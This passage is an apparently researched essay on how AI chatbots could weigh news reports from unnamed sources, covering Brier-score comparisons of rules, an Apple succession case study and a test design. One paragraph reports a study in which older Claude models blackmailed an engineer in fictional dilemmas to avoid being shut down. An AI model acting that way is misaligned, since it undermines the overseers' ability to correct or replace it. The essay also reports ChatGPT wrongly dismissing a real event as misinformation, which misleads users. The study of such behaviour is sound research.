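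But the lack of search doesn't explain why ChatGPT was so confident, or why it blamed misinformation. Both models' training data had ended long before the capture. Claude treated that gap as a reason to check, while ChatGPT treated it as evidence that nothing had happened.

Post-training seems to affect whether a model declines to answer questions about events missing from its training data. *LLMLagBench* (2025) tested models with questions about events from after their training data ended. Gemini 2.5 Flash declined to answer 99% of them, while Gemma 3-4B declined only 13%. Declining is much better than denying that an event happened, because it doesn't mislead users into thinking a true report is false.

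Suspicion may have contributed more directly to Perplexity's error. Its spokesperson, Jesse Dwyer, told WIRED that the system had flagged the question as "likely fraud". CJR explains that such a flag can lead the system to spend less computing power on a question, which may then get an answer based on old information. The system may therefore have skipped the search that would have confirmed the question's premise.

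ChatGPT apparently hadn't read any reports of the capture, so the case doesn't show that it distrusts unnamed sources. It does show that a model can use "misinformation" to explain anything it doesn't know about. More training in doubt could make this more common, especially if the training examples contain many hoaxes and few surprising events that really happened.

### How far trained doubt might spread

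A company can't train a model on every kind of unnamed source, so it has to hope the model will apply the lesson sensibly to new ones. The best evidence on how to achieve this comes from research on a different problem, *Teaching Claude Why*, in which Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to stop older Claude models from behaving badly in fictional dilemmas, for instance by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. They didn't test whether any of this training affected how the models judged news sources.

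Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI refusing to misbehave in similar dilemmas reduced its rate of bad behaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the example answers also discussed the ethics of the decision, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of these examples reduced it to about 1%.

The researchers got a similar result from a set of examples 28 times smaller, in which users asked for advice about their own ethical dilemmas. The model trained on these also did better on a wider range of tests. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. When they skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles, the rate of bad behaviour was 19%.

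Training on cases alone also left problems in other situations. After Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas like those in the test, its blackmail rate fell to nearly zero, but it still misbehaved far more often than later models in situations very different from those dilemmas.

If source judgement works the same way, thousands of articles labelled "doubt this" or "believe this" would be a poor way to teach it. The model might learn to be careful with newspaper articles that resemble the examples, but still repeat a rumour from a podcast transcript. Or it might learn that a missing name means a false claim. Explanations could help it avoid both errors. For the Harwick story, an example answer might explain that the official attended the meeting, that the newspaper knows who the official is, and that neither fact shows what the finance ministry will decide.

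But a model can also generalize from a bad explanation. Suppose a company taught its model not to believe people who hide their names, because they can't be held responsible. The model might then distrust an immigrant's pseudonymous account of her own life, an unsigned article that names all its sources, or a photograph with no credit. Kutasov and colleagues also say they don't fully understand why some of their methods work, and they studied only Anthropic's models. Their results are a good reason to try teaching explanations, but a company would still have to check which true reports its model had started to reject.

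### Who gains from a blanket discount

A blanket discount on unnamed sources would affect some people more than others, which is worse than rejecting true reports at random. A minister can deny a story under her own name at little risk, while the civil servant who revealed it might lose his job if he were named. A model that gives more weight to named sources will therefore tend to favour the minister, adding to the preference many models already have for government sources.

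Some invented numbers show how large the effect could be. The Courier's first Harwick story had a likelihood ratio of 16, which raised the chance that the minister wants to close the line from 10% to 64%. Suppose her ministry denies it. Governments often deny leaks, so the ministry might do so 80% of the time if the story were true and 95% of the time if it were false. The denial would have a likelihood ratio of 0.84 and would lower the chance only slightly, to 60%.

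A model with a blanket discount might cut the Courier's ratio from 16 to 4. If it also gave the denial a ratio of one quarter because a named official issued it, the two ratios would cancel out and the chance would return to 10%. The ministry could then make the model ignore such a leak by denying it.

Powerful people also use anonymity. Politicians leak plans to test public opinion, and an official can attack an opponent anonymously without having to defend the accusation in public. If models fully trusted unnamed officials, they would help spread these leaks and accusations.

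Axios cited an unnamed "senior administration official" who said that Anthropic had asked whether the US military used its software in the raid to capture Maduro, and that this had caused concern at the Pentagon. An Anthropic spokesperson denied that the company had made any such call. The usual roles were reversed here, so a blanket discount on unnamed sources would favour the company over the government. These two statements don't show which is true, or whether the administration planted the claim. But the official was criticising a company whose contract the government was reconsidering, so the government may have had an interest in getting the claim published.

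Both arguments hold for some sources, which is a reason not to treat all unnamed people alike. Discounting every unnamed source makes planted stories less useful, and an official with a true story can usually hold a press conference instead. But the civil servant in the Harwick story has no safe way to speak publicly. If a model rejects his account unless he is named, he has to risk his job to be believed, and many people in his position would probably keep quiet.

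## Which rule should a model follow, and how could it be tested?

A company has to decide how its chatbot will treat people like the Harwick civil servant, and there are at least five rules it could choose. Suppose the model finds the Courier's later story, which cited two officials who attended the meeting with the minister. Each rule would give the commuter a different answer:

| Rule | Possible answer |
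|---|---|
| Exclude unnamed sources | "I found no announcement that the Harwick line will close." |
| Apply a blanket discount | "The minister may want to close the line, but anonymous reports are often wrong." |
| Trust the outlet | "The minister wants to close the line if the finance ministry agrees." |
| Weigh each claim by its sourcing | "The minister probably wants to close the line, but the finance ministry hasn't agreed." |
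| Report the sourcing and leave judgement to the reader | "Two officials who attended a meeting told the Courier that the minister wants to close the line if the finance ministry agrees. The ministry denies having decided." |

### The case for and against each rule

Excluding unnamed sources is the simplest rule, and it stops officials from using a chatbot to spread anonymous attacks. Some Americans would probably support it. In *Most Americans see a place for anonymous sources in news stories*, a survey of 10,300 US adults, Gottfried and Walker (2020) found that 18% thought journalists should never use anonymous sources. The main objection is that the model would withhold true stories that nobody can safely tell under their own name. It could also mislead the commuter, who might hear that there is no announcement and conclude that the line is safe.

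A blanket discount keeps these stories but lowers belief in all of them equally. Many readers seem to apply one. "Anytime anyone quotes an anonymous source, it's a suspect," a teacher says in *Designing Transparency Cues in Online News Platforms to Promote Trust* (Bhuiyan, Whitley and colleagues, 2021). *Authoritative/Informed, and Named Sources*, a news literacy lesson from Digital Resource Center, teaches that named sources are better because they are accountable for what they say, though it also gives students questions to ask about anonymous ones. A discount of the right size would be well calibrated, but it can't distinguish a witness from someone repeating gossip.

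Trusting the outlet lets a model benefit from checks it can't repeat, such as an editor asking for the source's name. *NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of this rule to grade chatbots' news answers. It sorts each cited source into one of six types, such as "scholarly", "journalistic" or "informal", and records whether a state controls the outlet. A formula combines these two judgements into a score from 0 to 100. Like any source prior, the score stays the same however well a particular claim is sourced.

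An essay from the Prindle Institute compares trusting an anonymous source because a news outlet quotes it to believing a stranger's conspiracy theory because an honourable friend passed it on. If the friend doesn't know who the stranger is either, the friend can't vouch for the claim. This is a strong objection to relying on an outlet that quotes an unidentified account, but a much weaker one when the reporter knows the source's name and job.

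News literacy teachers usually recommend weighing each claim. The News Literacy Project advises readers to check how often the reporter uses unnamed sources and whether they cover the subject regularly. FiveThirtyEight's *When to trust a story that uses unnamed sources* (2017), a guide by a political reporter, gives five tips. The Weaker Party's blog post *From 538* (2020) lists them, and they include looking for several sources and specific details, and being suspicious of predictions that nobody can verify. Weighing each claim is the only rule that lets a model believe the witness and doubt the gossip. But it requires good judgement, and a model that misreads the sourcing may be confidently wrong.

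A model could describe a story's sources and leave the judgement to readers. The fact-checking site Snopes did this in 2017, when readers asked about a report in The Intercept that the Trump administration was considering a private spy network. The report relied on unnamed current and former intelligence officials. Snopes described these sources, noted that a named security official and an unnamed CIA spokesperson had denied the story, and explained when journalists should grant anonymity. This approach could be useful even if the model's own judgement were poor. But many readers want to know whether a story is probably true, and they may know less than the model about how to interpret the sourcing.

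### Scoring the rules on 100 reports

Suppose a model reads 100 invented reports from unnamed people. Fifty are well sourced, and 85% of these are true. The other 50 are speculative, and 20% of these are true. Overall, 52.5% of the reports are true.

The Brier score measures how close the model's stated probabilities are to what happened. For each report, take the stated probability, subtract 1 if the report was true or 0 if it was false, and square the result. The score is the average of these squares, so lower is better and 0 is perfect. A model that always says 90% scores 0.01 on each true report and 0.81 on each false one:

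0.525 × 0.01 + 0.475 × 0.81 = 0.39

In the last two columns below, a report counts as accepted if the model gives it more than a 50% chance and rejected if the model gives it less. The figures are averages, so they include half reports.

| Stated probability | Rule it resembles | Brier score | False reports accepted | True reports rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 90% | Trusting a good outlet | 0.39 | 47.5 | 0 |
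| Always 10% | Excluding unnamed sources, if users take silence as a no | 0.43 | 0 | 52.5 |
| Always 50% | A blanket discount | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 85% or 20%, by type | Weighing each claim | 0.14 | 7.5 | 10 |

The model that always outputs 50% avoids both kinds of error only because 50% favors neither answer. A perfectly calibrated blanket discount would output 52.5% every time, but its score would be better by less than 0.001.

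Weighing each claim scores much better here because the model sorts every report correctly. If it put a quarter of each type in the wrong group, its score would worsen to 0.25, the same as the best blanket discount. Adjusting its probabilities for these mistakes, from 85% and 20% to 69% and 36%, would improve its score to 0.22. Sorting mistakes are a real risk, since the models in Vincent, Shi and Fang's benchmark often missed a source's justification.

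The gain from sorting reports also depends on how much the two types differ in accuracy. If 55% of the well-sourced reports and 50% of the speculative ones were true, sorting them would barely help. For takeover rumours, at least, the difference in accuracy between reports of talks and speculation was large.

The Brier score doesn't apply directly to a model that reports a claim's sourcing without an estimate of how likely the claim is to be true. The probability that readers settle on is what matters in that case.

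### How readers react to unnamed sources

In Gottfried and Walker's survey, 67% of Americans said journalists should use anonymous sources only in special cases, and 15% said they were always acceptable. For 68% of respondents, an anonymous source had at least some influence on whether they found a story credible. Republicans were more than twice as likely as Democrats to say it had a great deal of influence (31% versus 13%). Two readers could therefore judge a story's credibility very differently from the same description of its source.

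In experiments, the effect of anonymity varies:

- Smith (2007), in *Impact Of Unnamed Sources On Credibility Not Certain*, found that people gave similar credibility ratings to named and unnamed versions of a story about whistle-blowing.
- Pjesivac and Rui (2014) tested 620 people in the United States and China. Both groups found stories with only anonymous sources less credible.
- Duncan, Culver and colleagues varied whether a political story named its source, whether it quoted the source directly, and the source's political connection to the story. Each change had little or no effect by itself, but together they changed how credible people found the story.

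This may be because readers can easily see why a whistle-blower would hide their name, but not why every source in an ordinary story would. The experiments measured how credible people found a story, not whether their judgements were right, and finding a false story less credible would be an improvement.

The kind of evidence a story cites also affects how credible readers find it. In the Brechner Center's *Study* (2025), 1,210 US residents found stories based on public records more credible than the same stories citing academic experts, social media or no source. Citing social media made a story no more credible than citing nothing. This suggests that people would, usually rightly, find "according to documents the Courier obtained" more persuasive than "reportedly".

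### Labels in AI answers

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed AI search results to a representative sample of US adults as part of an experiment with 4,927 people. Adding references increased trust by about as much when the links were broken or invented as when they were valid. Highlighting how certain the AI was reduced trust, even when the highlighting marked some text as high confidence. Readers may treat any mention of uncertainty as a reason to doubt the whole answer, and so apply the blanket discount themselves.

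*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) tested several ways of showing confidence and sources in an experiment with 5,151 people. Each person saw one chatbot answer about a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug, and half of the answers were wrong. On a five-point scale for accuracy, people rated answers marked as high confidence 3.77 and those marked as low confidence 3.62. They rated right answers 3.78 and wrong ones 3.63, so they could barely tell them apart. After they learned whether the answer was correct, the type of label no longer affected their trust.

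People trusted percentages less than simple labels such as "high confidence". In interviews, some thought a percentage was the chance that the answer was right, while others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. A model that gives a figure such as "73%" may therefore confuse readers unless it explains what the number refers to. Most of the researchers worked at Meta, and none of the questions involved news, so the results are only a rough guide to how people would read an answer about a leak.

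Labels can also change how people judge unlabelled claims. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes earlier research on this "implied truth effect". When only some items carried a warning, people found the others more credible, even after the researchers explained how they chose which items to label. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) describes a similar problem with labels on AI-generated pictures. People became more sceptical of true claims illustrated with labelled pictures, and more willing to believe false claims illustrated with human-made ones.

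If a chatbot mentions sourcing only when a source is anonymous, readers may assume it has verified everything else. It should therefore attribute every important claim, including those from named people.

On this evidence, the best policy combines two of the rules. The model should weigh each claim, then describe the sourcing and give its own view in words. Readers can use the description if they distrust the model's judgement, and those who can't interpret the description still get the model's view. If the model can't judge the quality of the sourcing, it should only describe it.

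### Seven steps for weighing a report

A model could follow these steps when a claim depends on unnamed people:

1. Find the first report and read its exact wording.
2. Count the independent reports, treating copies and rewrites as part of the original.
3. Read the basis of knowledge, and work out which parts of the claim it covers.
4. Note what the source might gain, and exactly what any denial denies.
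5. Set a confidence for each part of the claim, starting from its base rate.
6. Write an attribution that names the outlet, describes the source, and keeps any conditions or disputes.
7. Revise the answer when the claim resolves, and record which parts were right.

### Applying the steps to Tim Cook's departure

In November 2025, the Financial Times reported that Apple was preparing for its chief executive, Tim Cook, to step down "as soon as next year". The outcome is now public, so the story can show how the steps work.

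A search at the time could have returned Reuters' *Apple ramps up succession planning* (2025) on the Vietnamese site VnExpress, under a headline saying that Cook "is expected to step down next year". The text credits the Financial Times. The Irish Times' *Apple intensifies succession planning for CEO Tim Cook* (2025), a licensed copy of the Financial Times original, more cautiously reports that Apple's board and senior executives had intensified their preparations but had made no final decisions about the successor, and that the timing of any announcement could change.

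Free Malaysia Today's *Apple intensifies succession planning for CEO Tim Cook* (2025) and Reuters' *FT* (2025), on China Daily's Hong Kong site, also repeat the Financial Times story, so all of these pages count as one report.

Other journalists then did their own reporting. MacRumors' *Gurman* (2025) reports that Bloomberg's Mark Gurman called the story "simply false" and said he would be "shocked" if Cook left between late January and June. In January 2026, The New York Times cited three people close to Apple who said the company had sped up its succession planning, according to Daring Fireball's *The New York Times Profiles John Ternus* (2026). This gave the story some support, but the two newspapers may have spoken to some of the same people.

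The Financial Times and Bloomberg both did well in Ahern and Sosyura's study of takeover rumours, though on only a few rumours each. A model that judged rumours only by their outlet would have had little basis for choosing between the two.

The Financial Times described its sources as "several people familiar with discussions inside the tech group". They were probably in a position to know about the preparations, but the description doesn't show whether any of them had been in the boardroom. They were less able to know the date of Cook's departure, because Apple might not have chosen one yet.

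The sources' motives were unclear. Heise's *Report on Tim Cook's departure* says that observers suspected a deliberate leak, perhaps to see how investors would react. Gurman rejected this theory. If Apple had arranged the leak, the preparations would more likely have been real.

Apple declined to comment. In March, an ABC interviewer asked Cook about reports that he wanted to step back, and Cook replied, "No, I didn't say that." CNBC's headline said he had squashed the rumours. Gruber (2026) pointed out that Cook's answer would be just as true if he left in two weeks or stayed for five years. MacRumors' *Apple CEO Tim Cook Responds to Retirement Rumors* (2026) noted that he had neither confirmed nor denied that he would leave soon. According to FiveThirtyEight, a vague denial often means a story is accurate. But an executive with no plans to leave might give the same answer, so the model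 should have changed its estimate very little.

Setting a confidence requires some guesses. Suppose a 65-year-old who has run a company for 14 years has a 10% to 25% chance of leaving in the next calendar year, and that the Financial Times report has a likelihood ratio of 8. Bayes' rule then gives Cook a 47% to 73% chance of stepping down in 2026. Gurman's objection should lower this only slightly, because he mainly disputed a departure in the first half of the year.

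In January 2026, a model could have written:

"Tim Cook may well step down this year, but Apple hasn't announced it. The Financial Times reported in November that Apple was preparing for him to leave as soon as 2026, citing several people familiar with internal discussions. The New York Times has since reported that Apple has sped up its succession planning, citing three people close to the company. Bloomberg's Mark Gurman called the Financial Times story false and doesn't expect Cook to leave by the middle of the year."

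In April, Apple (2026) announced that Cook would become executive chairman and that John Ternus, its head of hardware engineering, would replace him on September 1. The handover took place that day, as Revell (2026), in *Apple enters a new era as John Ternus takes over as CEO*, reported. The model could then have checked each part of the reports:

| Claim | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Financial Times: Apple was preparing for Cook to leave as soon as 2026 | Very probably true, though Apple referred only to "long-term succession planning" |
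| Financial Times: Ternus was the most likely successor | He got the job |
| Bloomberg: Cook wouldn't leave by the middle of 2026 | True |
| Bloomberg: the Financial Times story was false | Very probably wrong |
| New York Times: Cook would probably become chairman | He became executive chairman |
| New York Times: Cook had told senior leaders he was tired | Unresolved |

Pixel Envy's *Tim Cook Is Stepping Down as Apple CEO in September* also describes the Financial Times and Bloomberg reports as both partly right, with the Financial Times closer to the truth. A test based only on the question "Did Cook leave by June?" would have marked the Financial Times wrong for something it never reported.

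### Designing a test

One story can't show that the steps work, especially when the person applying them already knows how it turned out. A test would need many real claims whose outcomes the model doesn't know, and invented claims that isolate the effect of sourcing.

For the first part, researchers could collect every anonymously sourced report that a group of outlets published in a certain period, until they had 200 that proved true and 200 that proved false. Before looking up what happened, they would write down what would make each claim true and by what date. The model would receive only pages published on or before the day of the report. The reports would also have to be newer than the model's training data, which might otherwise include the news that Ternus got the job.

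Two trained people would label each report's sourcing and outcome, and a third would settle disagreements. Clear written guidelines help labelers agree. When Wilde and colleagues refined theirs, experts' agreement on the type of source rose from 0.74 to 0.82. But their fact-checkers mark a claim "true" unless there is clear evidence against it. That rule would work badly for leaks, because every uncheckable story about a minister's private anger would count as true. The test needs an "unresolved" label, and researchers should leave claims with that label out of the accuracy scores.

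The second part would use 200 pairs of invented reports that differ only in their sourcing:

| Change to the report | What a good model should do |
|---|---|
| "An official who attended the meeting" becomes "a source" | Lower its confidence |
| The article loses its byline but keeps its named sources | Barely change its confidence |
| Two reprints appear beside the original | Keep the same confidence |
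| Two newspapers confirm the story with their own witnesses | Raise its confidence |

Some test pairs must call for more confidence, or a model could pass by giving every claim low confidence. Metales and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted every false claim in a set when three differently worded reports supported each one. When a note described the reports as rewrites of one story, the model accepted only 36% of the claims. They warn that the model follows such notes even when they may be wrong, so a mistaken note could make it reject true news.

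Researchers should report the Brier score and give separate figures for false claims accepted and true claims rejected, to show whether the model tends to reject claims whether or not they are true. They should also count missing answers separately. In one of Metales and colleagues' tests, phi4 accepted 50% of the false claims when answers without a verdict counted as rejections, but 61% when those answers were left out.

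The test should also check whether each answer describes the source correctly. Counting links isn't enough, because *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) found that chatbots' rates of citing web pages didn't match their accuracy. Gemini 3 Flash, for instance, cited at least one page in 98% of its answers.

### What the test would cost and miss

Most of the cost would be people's time. Suppose two people each spend 45 minutes on every one of the 400 real reports, and a third person spends 45 minutes on one report in five. That is 660 hours of work, or about $40,000 at $60 an hour. Running five models three times on all 800 real and invented reports would produce 12,000 answers, which would cost $600 at five cents each. These are rough guesses, and they leave out the cost of writing the invented pairs and collecting reports that turn out to be unresolved.

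Even then, the results would be imprecise. If a model rejected 20% of the 200 true claims, the margin of error would be about 5.5 percentage points. The test could detect training that makes a model reject many more true reports, but not training that causes only a small increase.

Timing is a harder problem because a takeover rumour can take a year to resolve, and by then the developer may have replaced the model. Researchers could record a new model's probabilities for open claims and score them once the claims are resolved, but the developer would have to release the model before seeing the results. Once the questions were public, developers could also train on them, so researchers would need new ones regularly. Wilde and colleagues replace about 500 of their roughly 3,000 prompts every month.

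The test would provide little evidence of how well a model judges claims that are never confirmed or disproved, which include many leaks about diplomacy, intelligence and private conversations. A model that did well on company takeovers and railway closures might still judge such claims poorly. Some accurate reports would also count as false because publishing them changed the outcome.

It also wouldn't show whether the answers help readers. To test that, researchers could show people different answers about the same report, ask them how likely the claim is to be true, and calculate a Brier score for their estimates. A plain "probably" might help people more than a careful description of two officials at a meeting.
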